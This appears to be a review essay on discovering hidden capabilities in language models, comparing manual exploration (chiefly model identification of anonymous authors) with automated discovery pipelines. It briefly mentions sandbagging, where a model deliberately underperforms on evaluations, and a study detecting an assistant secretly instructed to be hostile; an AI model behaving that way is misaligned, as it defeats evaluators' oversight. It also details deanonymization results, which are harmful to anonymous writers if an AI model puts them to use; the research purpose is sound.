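# Finding hidden capabilities in language models: generated prompts and clustered internal states compared with manual search

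## What hidden capabilities are and how a search for them is built

A hidden capability is something a language model can do reliably under at least one way of asking, but which the usual prompts and benchmarks do not show. Language models learn by predicting large amounts of text, and nobody specifies in advance which skills this will produce. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, cover the skills somebody thought to test. Developers and regulators rely on these tests when deciding whether a model is safe to release, so an ability the tests miss may be discovered only after people are using the model.

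People have mostly looked for hidden capabilities by hand, trying things and following up on anything odd. The automated alternative is to generate many prompts, measure which ones put the model into unfamiliar internal states, group those states, and test whether a group corresponds to a real ability. No known published study runs that whole procedure on a language model and compares it with human explorers, so the evidence for and against it comes from studies of its separate stages.

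### Capability and tendency

What a model can do is a different matter from what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form, which they take from the statistics of school and psychological testing. For a capability, more is always better, and the probability of success on a task is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big),$$

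where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the sharpness of the step from failure to success, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A tendency (they call it a propensity) can do harm by excess as well as by lack. They therefore multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only inside a band. In their example a model with a liking for red must pick the fuller of two pots, a red one with \$100 and a blue one with \$101. Even a slight preference for red makes it fail, although it may compare the two numbers perfectly well.

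How reliable must a success be before it counts? Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, treat a capability as present in a model $M$ when

$$\mathbb{E}_{q,\,p}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \geq \tau,$$

that is, when the average score $m$ over many questions $q$ and many prompt wordings $p$ stays clearly above a baseline $\tau$, and small changes of wording do not destroy it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise sets a minimum probability of success in order to keep out lucky guesses. A search that runs thousands of prompts needs some rule of this kind, because a few of them will succeed by accident.

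Averaging over wordings can miss hidden capabilities, though, because an ability that appears under one wording in twenty can easily fall below $\tau$. Balasubramanian and colleagues call a capability latent if prompting or an intervention on the model's internals can bring it out, and absent if the model would need explicit training to acquire it. A search for hidden capabilities has to use a weaker standard of reliable success on fresh questions under at least one way of asking. Elicitation is evaluators' term for getting a model to show what it can do, whether by prompting, examples, tools or further training. Success after further training is harder to interpret, since enough training will teach the model something it could not do before.

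### Why a capability stays hidden

Hidden capabilities are often ones that nobody thought to test. For example, people discovered by hand that language models can identify who wrote an unsigned text. This ability was easy to test, but no benchmark covered it.

A poor prompt can also hide an ability from people who are testing for it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model can detect tampering with its own computation. They added a vector representing a concept, such as "death" or "programming", to the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, while it processed the opening turn of a conversation. Then they removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. When asked without further context, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2%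 without one, which a tester would probably read as inability. When the prompt included a document about how such detection might work, the probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. Readings from inside the network showed a strong "yes" around layers 58 to 62 of 64, which the last two or three layers then weakened.

The best of the 24 combinations that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried padded the prompt with meaningless filler text and asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient. It reached 84% accuracy. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the document that was meant to help cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A search that tries one sensible wording per task will miss abilities, and common sense is a poor guide to which wording will work.

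Later training can also hide capabilities. Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the base model as a simulator of many characters, from which post-training draws out and refines one, the Assistant. If this is right, some abilities could remain in the network without ever appearing in the Assistant's answers.

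Researchers have documented cases of suppression. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes models that stopped reasoning properly after a later round of instruction training. Forcing them to begin a reasoning passage did not help, but a few updates of training on worked solutions did. The experimenters had decided beforehand how fast a recovery must be to count as evidence that the skill was suppressed rather than lost, which partly answers the worry that the training taught it afresh. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports a milder case that could be largely reversed without training. GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4.1 at holding back unrequested advice in emotional conversations, but one added instruction restored much of the restraint. Outsiders cannot tell what caused the change without access to OpenAI's training. A model may also score low on purpose, which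 evaluators call sandbagging.

If post-training hides things, the base model might be a better place to look for them. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, gave a 7-billion-parameter assistant a secret instruction to wish the user harm while behaving helpfully, and removed every answer that revealed the instruction. The base model then scored how probable each remaining answer was after a description of a secretly hostile assistant, and again after a neutral description. Combined over batches of 30 answers, these scores distinguished the secretly hostile assistant from an ordinary one with an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The assistant scored 0.36 when it was shown the two candidate prompts and asked which had produced each answer.

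However, the comparison changes both the model and the way of reading it. In a parallel test with number sequences, Amram read the assistant's own probabilities with the true secret prompts in place, and these separated the sources better than the base model's did. So the information was in the assistant too, but asking for it in words failed to bring it out. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gives further evidence against the idea that base models have hidden abilities that post-trained models lack. Its base models did not recover what their post-trained versions could not, and on simple rules planted by the experimenters they did no better in nearly every case. On software repair, *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) found several parts of the workflow already present in base models but less dependable, though the base and post-trained models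 ran under different protocols. A base model is worth searching alongside the assistant, but it does not generally seem to have more capabilities to find.

### Internal states, text embeddings and features

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own vector of activations, $h_{l,t} \in \mathbb{R}^d$ for layer $l$ and token $t$, where $d$ is usually in the thousands. Each of these vectors is an internal state. A prompt has one for every token at every layer, so researchers have to choose which to use. Balasubramanian and colleagues use the final token's vector at each layer. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, average the vectors of the tokens in each sentence.

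A text embedding is also a vector, but it comes from a separate encoder network that places texts of similar meaning close together. It contains no direct information about the model under study, so two prompts with similar embeddings can still cause quite different computations in that model.

Raw internal states are hard to read, because a single activation usually takes part in many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that rewrites an internal state as a short list of active features drawn from a large dictionary. In its standard form it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss that it minimises in training:

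$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

Here $h$ is the internal state, a list of $d$ numbers, and $f$ is the list of $n$ feature strengths, where $n$ is the size of the dictionary and usually much larger than $d$. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ (of size $n \times d$) and the offset $b_{\text{enc}}$ turn the state into feature strengths, and ReLU replaces negative strengths with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ (of size $d \times n$) is one feature's direction. The reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is the sum of these directions, weighted by their strengths, plus the offset $b_{\text{dec}}$. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total feature strength, which drives most strengths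 to zero; $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Researchers usually fix the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ at length one, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking $f$ and lengthening the directions to compensate.

A common variant, the Top-K SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest strengths. Venhoff and colleagues use it with a dictionary of only 5 to 50 features, so it effectively sorts sentences into groups. Many features in larger dictionaries have a readable meaning, such as a language, a topic or a tone. But the loss rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction, so features need not correspond to abilities.

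The word "latent" causes confusion because it can mean an activation vector, an SAE feature or a text embedding, and published methods differ on which they use. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for both features and activations within a single section. In "latent capability" it means only "dormant". Two methods for finding "novel latents" may therefore measure the novelty of different things, so a prompt can be new by one measure and ordinary by the other.

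### The search in five stages

1. **Generate prompts.** A person, a script or a language model writes many varied prompts. If a language model does it, that model is the scientist model and the one under study is the subject model, a division of labour that *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) uses.
2. **Record internal states.** The subject model processes each prompt, and a program stores the vector at a chosen layer and token, or the SAE features computed from it.
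3. **Score novelty.** The program compares each new item with an archive of earlier ones. The novelty score is a number for how far the new item lies from those in the archive.
4. **Cluster.** An algorithm groups the states that scored as novel.
5. **Test.** Someone guesses what ability a group might mark, writes fresh tasks that need it, and measures whether the subject model succeeds.

In an invented example, the subject model processes the prompt "Here are the heights of high tide at a harbour on twenty successive days. On which days was the moon full or new?" and the program stores a vector of the 4,096 numbers at layer 20 for the last token. The archive holds mostly trivia, translation and sums. The new vector lies further from its nearest neighbours than almost any earlier one, so the program keeps it. Clustering groups the prompt with thirty others, about hourly temperatures, shop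 sales and heartbeats, which all involve a cycle hidden in a list of numbers. The scientist model generates the hypothesis that the prompts in this group all use an ability to find periods in raw data, and writes 200 new series with known periods to test it. If the subject model finds the period in 170 of them, and still does so when the wording changes, the search has found a capability. If it finds the period in only 12, the cluster reflected a shared topic or format rather than that ability.

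Only the final stage measures whether the model succeeds at a task, since a state can be unfamiliar just because the prompt is gibberish or in Welsh. Researchers can check the search as a whole in two ways. They can report coverage, the share of features or regions of the space that a set of prompts has reached, or they can train a behaviour into the subject model and see whether the search finds it.

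### The concept-space study

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, presented by Park, Okawa and colleagues at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, is a well-known demonstration in small image generators that a model can develop a capability internally before its outputs show it. The paper studied diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step. The training images, 32 pixels on a side, showed large red, large blue and small red circles but no small blue ones, so a model could draw a small blue circle only by combining a known size with a known colour. The experimenters plotted the models' outputs during training on a chart of colour against size, which they called concept space. The outputs for "small blue" first drifted towards one of the familiar classes and then turned sharply towards the right answer.

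They took copies of one such model from different points in training and asked each for a small blue circle in three ways. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs succeeded from about 8,000 training steps and others never did. With exaggerated prompts, which specified a bluer blue than any in training, all the runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps. So did a direct edit to $h$, which in this study is the vector into which the model converts the prompt:

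$$h' = h + \alpha\, h_{\text{blue}} - \beta\, h_{\text{large}},$$

where $h_{\text{blue}}$ and $h_{\text{large}}$ are the parts of $h$ that stand for those concepts, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the edit.

The unusual methods got more attempts than the ordinary prompts. Park and colleagues tried five degrees of exaggeration and reported the best, and they swept over sixteen settings of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. But extra attempts do not explain the timing, because none of the methods worked before the turn in the path. In a further experiment, they took the prompt-reading part of a finished model that responded to ordinary prompts and transplanted it into earlier copies. Those copies produced the right picture from about the same point in training as under the other methods. This suggests that the model could already draw small blue circles by then, and that later training mostly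 connected the prompt to that ability. In a test with photographs of celebrities, a model trained without pictures of women in hats never drew one on request in two million steps, while edits to its representations produced such pictures from around step 500,000.

Park and colleagues hypothesize that generative models in general acquire hidden capabilities suddenly, and that ordinary prompts may fail to reveal them. Their evidence comes from toy images and one set of faces, and they list the simplicity of the set-up among the study's limitations.

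Later work on language models supports parts of it. Balasubramanian and colleagues extracted a direction for step-by-step reasoning from a larger model and added it to the internal states of the base model Qwen1.5-7B. Without any prompt to reason in steps, its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 8.0% to 20.1%, slightly above the 18.2% that the post-trained version reached with such a prompt. Venhoff and colleagues steered base models to see how much of the reasoning models' advantage they could recover. They recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but only 11% for models trained to imitate a stronger model's written solutions. The reasoning model supplied the signal for when to steer and the data for fitting the steering vectors, so the base model did not do this alone. Still, the contrast suggests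 that base models already have much of the hidden ability behind the reasoning gains from some kinds of later training, but mostly lack it for others. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that there may be no single answer to whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities, because it depends on the state of the base model beforehand.

Other results fit less well. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, followed the model CrystalCoder through training and found the reverse order. Steering its internal states towards anger began to have an effect only at about 68% of training, long after the model could express anger in response to a prompt. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) found that models could handle the separate parts of a word-form task hundreds of billions of tokens before they could combine them, so finding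 the parts inside a model would not have shown the whole ability. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), a direction taken from a base model made the reasoning model go back and correct itself but did not do the same in the base model. A representation can evidently exist before the model uses it. A failed intervention also doesn't prove that an ability is absent, since *Steering off Course* (2025) found that steering methods that work on some language models fail on others, and that no discernible pattern in the differences between the models explains why.

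## How people find capabilities by hand

The ability to name the author of an unsigned text is perhaps the best-documented capability that users have found by hand. The evidence began as forum remarks and now includes a large study, so we can check how accurate the informal reports were.

### From an odd answer to a test

Manual search has no standard protocol, but it tends to follow the same steps. Someone uses a model without a particular test in mind and gets an answer that the model should not have been able to give. They then try variations, for example by shortening the text, changing the subject or using another model, to find out what the answer depends on. Because a language model's output is partly random, they also need to generate many continuations of the same prompt to learn how often the answer appears. Finally, they run a controlled test on new material, which should rule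 out more ordinary explanations.

The journalist Kelsey Piper tests each new model by pasting in unpublished drafts and asking who wrote them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of a column about television, as she reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (Piper, 2026). ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both well-known bloggers.

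She then tried other kinds of text, and Opus 4.7 also named her as the author of a school progress report, a film review, a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words of the novel. ChatGPT also recognized her as the author of the film review and the essay. A week before, the previous version of Claude had attributed the film review to someone else.

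To check that the model wasn't reading her account details, Piper used a private session with memory off, had a friend repeat the test on his own computer, and ran it through the API, which programs use to query a model directly. The result was the same each time. Her most useful check was probably trying passages by friends who publish little under their own names, because it showed where the ability stops. Opus 4.7 failed to identify the writers, although it several times named other members of the same circle of friends, once including Piper herself.

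Her article reports single answers and no success rates. The amount of text the model needs to identify a writer also varies. According to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), the columnist Megan McArdle found that Claude needed 1,132 words from the opening of an unpublished novel, but fewer from a eulogy for her mother.

### The case for open-ended exploration

Arun Jose argued for open-ended exploration in his 2024 post *The Case for More Ambitious Language Model Evals*. The post begins with abilities he expected to be hard to discover with a chat model. Evaluators mostly test tuned models on specified tasks in specified settings, and he thinks this misses abilities that nobody foresaw. He thinks observing models freely should produce more surprises, and compares this to Jane Goodall's fieldwork, in which she watched chimpanzees in the wild and learned that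 they make tools.

His main example is the capability Piper ran into later. People who explore base models call it truesight, which is a model's ability to infer things about the writer that the text does not state. *Truesight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a plausible reason why training would produce it. The next token in a text depends heavily on who is writing. An economist and a high-school student continue the same sentence differently, so a model that can tell them apart predicts better, and training rewards this ability even if nobody set out to teach it.

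Early demonstrations used base models and a very simple prompt. The experimenter pasted in a new comment and added a line for the date and a line reading "Author:", so that the natural way to continue was with a name. The GPT-4 base model completed this prompt correctly for one prolific LessWrong commenter. Since a base model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, the experimenter can also measure how much the text contributed:

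$$\text{gain} = \ln P(\text{name} \mid \text{text}) - \ln P(\text{name})$$

The gain is measured in nats. If a name has a probability of 1 in 10,000 without the text and 1 in 10 with it, the gain is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats. The final probability can still be low when the gain is large, so someone who looks only at the model's top answer would miss the gain.

Two replies weaken the example. The commenter had written more than 11,000 comments on the site, so the model had seen an unusual amount of his prose. GPT-4o, a chat model, also named him, so the ability was not confined to base models.

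A later informal test also seemed to favour base models, but it does not show that chat training removed the ability to identify authors. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight asked ten chat models who had written a post he was about to publish. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 got it right, and five of the others said Scott Alexander. A reader then gave the post to the base version of Llama 3.1 with "Author:" at the end, and it answered "dynomiiiiiiiiiight", a spelling that dynomight suspects came from an old subscription form on his blog. Llama 3.1 was not among the ten chat models, and the reader had asked it in a different way, so chat training may not explain the difference. Amram's comparison of base and assistant models had a similar problem. By the time of Piper's test, a chat model could identify an author in reply to a plain question.

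The part of Jose's argument about fixed tasks still holds, since people found truesight while using models for other things. His expectation that chat models would hide it looks much weaker now.

### Style, subject or a leak?

Naming a writer correctly does not show how the model identified them. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026), who has published far less than Piper, repeated her experiment on himself. He wrote two new paragraphs about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject he had hardly mentioned online, and Opus 4.7 named him. When he asked Claude directly what it knew about him, it said it knew nothing. Asking a model what it can do, or whom it knows, would therefore not have uncovered this ability.

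His success rate was about 90% on the first day and about 15% on the next, under what he believed were the same conditions. He suspected a change in the system prompt, the hidden text that a chat service places before the conversation, but never found the cause. A 15% success rate is easy to miss, because a single attempt would fail 85% of the time and ten independent attempts would all fail with probability $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%. For someone checking only whether the ability exists, even 15% is interesting, provided that the model almost never gives his name for other people's writing.

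In the LessWrong discussion of *Claude knows who you are*, readers who tried it themselves got mixed results and suggested several other explanations, including leakage of information about the user into the prompt. A user's standing instructions carry over into private sessions, and one reader found that the system prompt stated his approximate location. Stevens still got correct answers after clearing his instructions, turning off web search and routing his connection through another country. Leakage is unlikely in Piper's case because she used the API.

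Subject matter is harder to rule out as an explanation. Kaj Sotala, a writer on LessWrong, asked Opus 4.7 for its five best guesses at who had written several of his articles. He came first each time, but the other names were always people from the same community, often with quite different styles. The model may have recognized the community and then chosen by topic, or it may have recognized him at once and filled the list with people like him. Stevens leans towards the second explanation because he had hardly ever written about jiu-jitsu, so the topic could not have given him away. Sotala, however, passed on a report that Claude keeps attributing another Finnish member's writing to him. A reader with four successes and four failures thought the successes came from his subject matter rather than his style.

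In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Mills makes a related objection to Piper's result. Piper is well known and the most typical writer of her niche, so her name may be the natural guess for anything in that style. One of Piper's readers suggested that the model had learned from public posts that she plays this guessing game.

These objections all depend on how often the model names the wrong author. If Claude names Kelsey Piper for half of all essays in her circle's style, then naming her for her own essays is weak evidence that it recognizes her writing. Her test on her friends' messages did produce wrong names, including her own. Another blogger's results also suggest limits. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all identified him from three short pieces of recent writing, but none did so from four drafts of his college application essays. A few people testing their own prose cannot settle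 the question. That would require a known set of authors, many texts from each, and a count of the wrong answers.

### From anecdote to benchmark

*Truesight* proposes a benchmark of this kind, called TruesightBench. It argues that the striking stories in the existing evidence show that something is possible, but not that the model can do it reliably. The benchmark would give the model a text $x$ and ask it to predict a fact $z$ about the author that $x$ does not state. The model would have to beat chance under controls.

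The design separates abilities that anecdotes run together. In attribute inference, the model picks the author's native language, region, education or profession from fixed options. In closed-set identification, it picks the author from $K$ candidates, so that guessing succeeds with probability $1/K$. Each task then runs again on altered copies of the same texts:

- With the names of people, places and organizations masked, a drop in accuracy would show that the model had relied on them.
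- With sentences shuffled and capitals and punctuation made uniform, a drop would point to layout and surface habits.
- After another language model has paraphrased the text, the content remains but much of the style is gone.

The benchmark would also recruit private writers whose texts have never been in any training data, and test them separately from public writers. If a model succeeds only on the public writers, it is matching texts to writers in its training data. Success on the private writers would show that it can infer an unfamiliar writer's language or profession from the text.

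Chat models may be able to infer more about a person's background than their replies show, since training can discourage such guesses as rude. The proposal therefore has the model choose between fixed answers, or reads the probabilities it assigns to them, instead of relying on what it says unprompted. The baselines are random guessing, always giving the most common answer, human judges, and classical stylometry, which applies a simple classifier to word frequencies, punctuation and sentence lengths. Without the stylometric baseline, a high score might only mean that the writers were easy to tell apart.

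The post was a plan, and its author did not expect to build the benchmark for at least a year. The plan leaves out naming an author without a list of candidates, the ability that made truesight famous. That is a reasonable choice, because naming someone depends on both recognizing their style and having heard of them. But a model could do badly on TruesightBench's private writers and still identify thousands of public ones.

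### What the measurements found

The open version now has a large test of its own. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked for the author's name, with no web access, candidate list or writing samples. The prompt told the model to answer even when unsure. Their strongest results came from Claude Fable 5.2:

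| Texts | What the model had to name | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 anonymous reviews for the 2020 ICML conference | the reviewer | 55% |
| Reviews for *Nature* journals | the reviewer | 78% |
| Stories by authors with over a million ratings on Goodreads | the author | 15 of 15 |
| Research papers on the preprint server arXiv | at least one author | 46% |
| Comments by Reddit users with over 500 posts in the past year | the username | 69% |

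The model cannot simply have memorized who wrote these texts, because neither the conference reviews nor their authorship had ever been public, and the other texts in the table appeared after its training data ended. When Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, which partly answers the worry that models attribute every text to a few famous names.

The results depend heavily on who the author is. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only each person's name and asked it to rate how familiar the person was. The rating predicted how often it identified that person's writing. It identified 92% of stories and 78% of public reviews by people it rated very familiar, 20% of stories by authors it rated moderately familiar, and under 2% of texts by people it rated completely unfamiliar. It recognized none of the 91 stories by unknown authors. Piper was therefore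 right that her friends were safe for now. Stevens, whom an earlier Claude model reported not knowing, looks like an exception.

Desai and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning helps, which users had been arguing about. Piper told Claude in the prompt that more reasoning would help, whereas Stevens later got steadier results by telling the model to answer by instinct. Raising Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased accuracy from 8% to 38% for Reddit users it rated a little familiar, but made almost no difference for those it rated very familiar (88% to 89%). Two people testing the same prompt by hand could easily have drawn opposite conclusions about it if one tried a well-known author and the other an obscure one.

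Rewriting a text with AI only partly protected its author from being identified. This suggests that models rely to some extent on what people write about, as several of Stevens's readers suspected. The high scores show that models can often name authors they know, which is a narrower ability than inferring a stranger's character from a paragraph.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) started with 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their real names. They removed the identifying details and gave a summary of each person's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were correct. It also seemed to identify 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts, though nobody had the true answers to check against. Each search cost between \$1 and \$4.

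The agent used clues that a human investigator would recognize, such as employers and interests, so the main change is in cost. Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link their real names to an account are probably easier to find than people trying to hide. Their 67% is not evidence for truesight in the stricter sense, but it does show why a capability found by hand needs to be defined before anyone measures it, since "the model can identify you" describes both experiments.

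*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) reported less success than Desai and colleagues. Without a database of writing samples, its agent had very limited success at finding an author in an open search. The choice of authors and models may explain much of the difference, given how much familiarity matters. The study also found that text embeddings were poor at matching authors, because they capture topic better than style. A search that compared prompts only by their embeddings could therefore group together two very different writers on the same subject.

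### Chess, photographs and machine-written prose

The form of a prompt can hide an ability, as it did with chess. People had already seen chat models play badly, but dynomight, a user, found that they played better with an unusual prompt format. He told them to repeat a text exactly and then continue from where it stopped, which he calls regurgitation. This makes a chat model behave roughly like a base model, and he recommended it to readers who wondered whether that was possible.

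Models' ability to work out where a photograph was taken surprised people at first, and within about a year researchers were testing it. The essayist Gwern Branwen's list of such finds, the *truesight (stylometry)* directory, includes a post calling GPT-4.5's skill at this "shockingly impressive". It also includes a 2025 report by Patterson that OpenAI's o3 beat a master-level player of GeoGuessr, a game of placing photographs on a map. o3 won even when the files contained false location data, so it is unlikely that it just read the answer from the file. In the same year, Jay and colleagues published an evaluation of how precisely models that accept images can locate photographs.

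Users were sometimes ahead of researchers. In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story, and many people mocked the magazine for it. Earlier studies had found that asking a model was a poor way to detect machine-written text, but Desai and colleagues found that the newest models match specialized detectors. On their sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) correctly judged the origin of both the prose and the ideas for 27% of documents, GPT-5.2 (2025) for 59%, and Fable 5.2 for 91%. A negative result from an older model can go out of date within months, whether it comes from a study or from a user's memory of one failed attempt.

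### Missing failures and thin records

Selective reporting is the most serious weakness of manual search. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words of unpublished work* (2026) reproduces a message in which Piper says she has secret tests that she reveals only "when they fall". Secrecy has the advantage of keeping the questions out of the training data, but it also means that the public hears about the successes and not about how many tests there were.

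One reader of Stevens's post illustrated the general problem with a hypothetical example. If a thousand people try the experiment each week and it works for ten, those ten announce the end of anonymity and the other 990 say nothing. Later measurements suggest that this 1% success rate is roughly right for people about whom Opus 5.5 reports no knowledge, but far too low for well-known writers. The anecdotes were true, but they came mostly from people for whom the method works best. Someone who writes a popular blog is more likely to be recognized, to try the experiment, and to have readers to tell about it.

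The people who search by hand are also few and similar to one another. Much of the public record on truesight comes from bloggers and members of one online community, who tested models on their own essays and so were well placed to notice when a model recognized their writing. An ability that matters to nurses or Welsh speakers could go unnoticed for much longer, because few of the people who publish such experiments would write a prompt that reveals it.

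People who search by hand often keep few records. dynomight ran his test a second time, with a hint that the author was not Scott Alexander, but did not save the results and reported them from memory. A reader had already objected that you learn little about any model by asking it only once. Stevens did better than most by publishing his prompt and his changing success rate, but he still could not reproduce the first day's results. A screenshot of one good answer is much weaker evidence than the years of notes behind Goodall's fieldwork.

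Explorers also can't fill the gaps by asking the model how it reached its answer. Claude justified one of its correct guesses by telling Piper that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed, a claim she doubts. Sotala found it citing topics he was fairly sure he had never written about. An explorer who believed these explanations would test the wrong thing. Human teams auditing a model with a planted objective have a known answer to check their theories against, but someone exploring an ordinary model can only run more tests.

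## Letting a language model propose the tests

A language model can write thousands of tests on many subjects and log every answer, so it could address the narrow interests and poor records of manual search. Lu, Hu and Clune tried this in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025). In their method, Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), a scientist model invents tests without starting from a list of skills, the subject model attempts them, and a program stores the tests that differ from those it already has.

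### How ACD works

ACD keeps an archive of tasks that starts with only trivial ones, such as repeating "Hello, world!". In each round, or generation, the scientist receives the code of one earlier task that the subject passed, along with summaries of several others. It must then propose a different task, preferably one that could expose a surprising ability or failure.

The scientist writes its proposal as a short Python program called a task family. The program lists exactly two concrete tasks, turns each into instructions for the subject, and scores the answer as 0 or 1. If a task has a single right answer, the program can check the subject's answer by comparing text or doing a calculation. For a story or an argument, it sends the instructions and the answer to GPT-4o, which acts as the judge. Lu and colleagues tell the scientist to use this judge unless code would score the answer better.

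The scientist then revises its draft in a step called self-reflection. The program runs the draft on the subject and returns the result to the scientist, which has up to five rounds to fix errors, remove hints and adjust the difficulty. The program saves only the families that the scientist marks as finished.

A novelty filter then checks the new family against the archive. The program writes a short text containing the family's name, its description, the capability it is meant to measure, its estimated difficulty, an example instruction and whether the subject succeeded. An encoder from OpenAI turns this text into an embedding, and the program finds the five archived families with the closest embeddings. GPT-4o compares the new family with these five and judges, without a numerical threshold, whether it is "interestingly new".

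ACD does not use the subject model's activations. The filter and the later clustering both use embeddings of task descriptions, which the subject affects only through a line recording whether it succeeded. ACD can therefore count two tasks as different because their descriptions differ, even when the subject solves both by the same computation. A different kind of search would measure novelty using the subject's activations.

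To score a family, the program has the subject reason through the task and answer, five times over, and counts a success rate of at least 60% as a pass. If the subject has probability $p$ of getting each attempt right, and the attempts are independent, it passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}.$$

A subject that guesses at a yes-or-no question passes half the time. A real ability that works on 25% of attempts passes only about 10% of the time, and one that works on 15%, as author identification did on Stevens's second day, passes about 3%. So the rule often passes guesses and usually misses the unreliable abilities that a search for hidden capabilities most needs to catch. All five attempts also use the same wording, although Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that wording can determine whether an ability shows.

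After the last generation, the program uses t-SNE to map the embeddings onto two dimensions, which can distort the distances between them, and groups them with the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN. GPT-4o names each group. The scientist then picks out surprising examples, comments on each group and writes a "Capability Report" on the subject's strengths and weaknesses. Lu and colleagues recommend using ACD to supplement existing tests.

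### Three runs and what they map

Lu and colleagues ran ACD for 5,000 generations with each of three pairs of models:

| Scientist | Subject | New tasks kept | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama3-8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

When GPT-4o played both roles, the clusters included code, poetry, contract drafting, recipes and logic puzzles. About 20% of proposals still passed the novelty filter at the end, so the search had not run out of new tasks. The run cost \$450. Lu and colleagues put the cost at about \$0.10 per task created, counting every proposal. Each task kept cost about \$0.34, still far less than a person would charge to write one.

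In three shorter runs of 500 generations each, GPT-4o produced similar maps of tasks. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that ACD can generate a stable "capability signature" for a model. The longer runs suggest that the signature depends largely on the scientist. When the subject changed from GPT-4o to the much weaker Llama3-8B, GPT-4o still proposed tasks in much the same categories. When Claude became the scientist, with GPT-4o still the subject, the categories changed a great deal. Nine of the 46 clusters, containing 633 tasks, have "quantum" in their names, and none is named for recipes, contracts or jokes, which all had clusters when GPT-4o was the scientist.

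GPT-4o ran the novelty filter every time, and it accepted 57% of Claude's proposals and 27% of its own. Lu and colleagues describe Claude's tasks as more creative and interdisciplinary, and they recommend using several scientist models together to widen the search. That seems sensible, but the number of tasks kept is a poor measure of how much was learned about the subject model. For example, a task about quantum-inspired storytelling is probably new to any archive, but success at it may only show that GPT-4o can write stories.

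The success rates are more informative about the subject. GPT-4o passed 70.2% of the tasks in its main puzzle cluster, whereas Llama3-8B passed 28.0% in its corresponding cluster. The two runs used different tasks, but Lu and colleagues also gave Llama3-8B all 1,330 tasks from GPT-4o's run, and it did much worse on those that needed several steps of reasoning. They describe its abilities as nearly a subset of GPT-4o's. This was partly to be expected, because the scientist had adapted the tasks to GPT-4o, so they were unlikely to reveal an ability that only Llama3-8B had.

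### Checking the showcased examples

To find the most surprising results, Lu and colleagues first asked crowd workers, who marked around 37% of tasks as surprising, far too many to be useful. They also had the model predict what people would find surprising, but it sometimes flagged trivial successes and missed failures that the researchers found striking. They finally chose the examples by hand, so the automated search still needed people to recognize a discovery. These examples are a good place to check the scoring because they have had more human attention than the rest of the archive.

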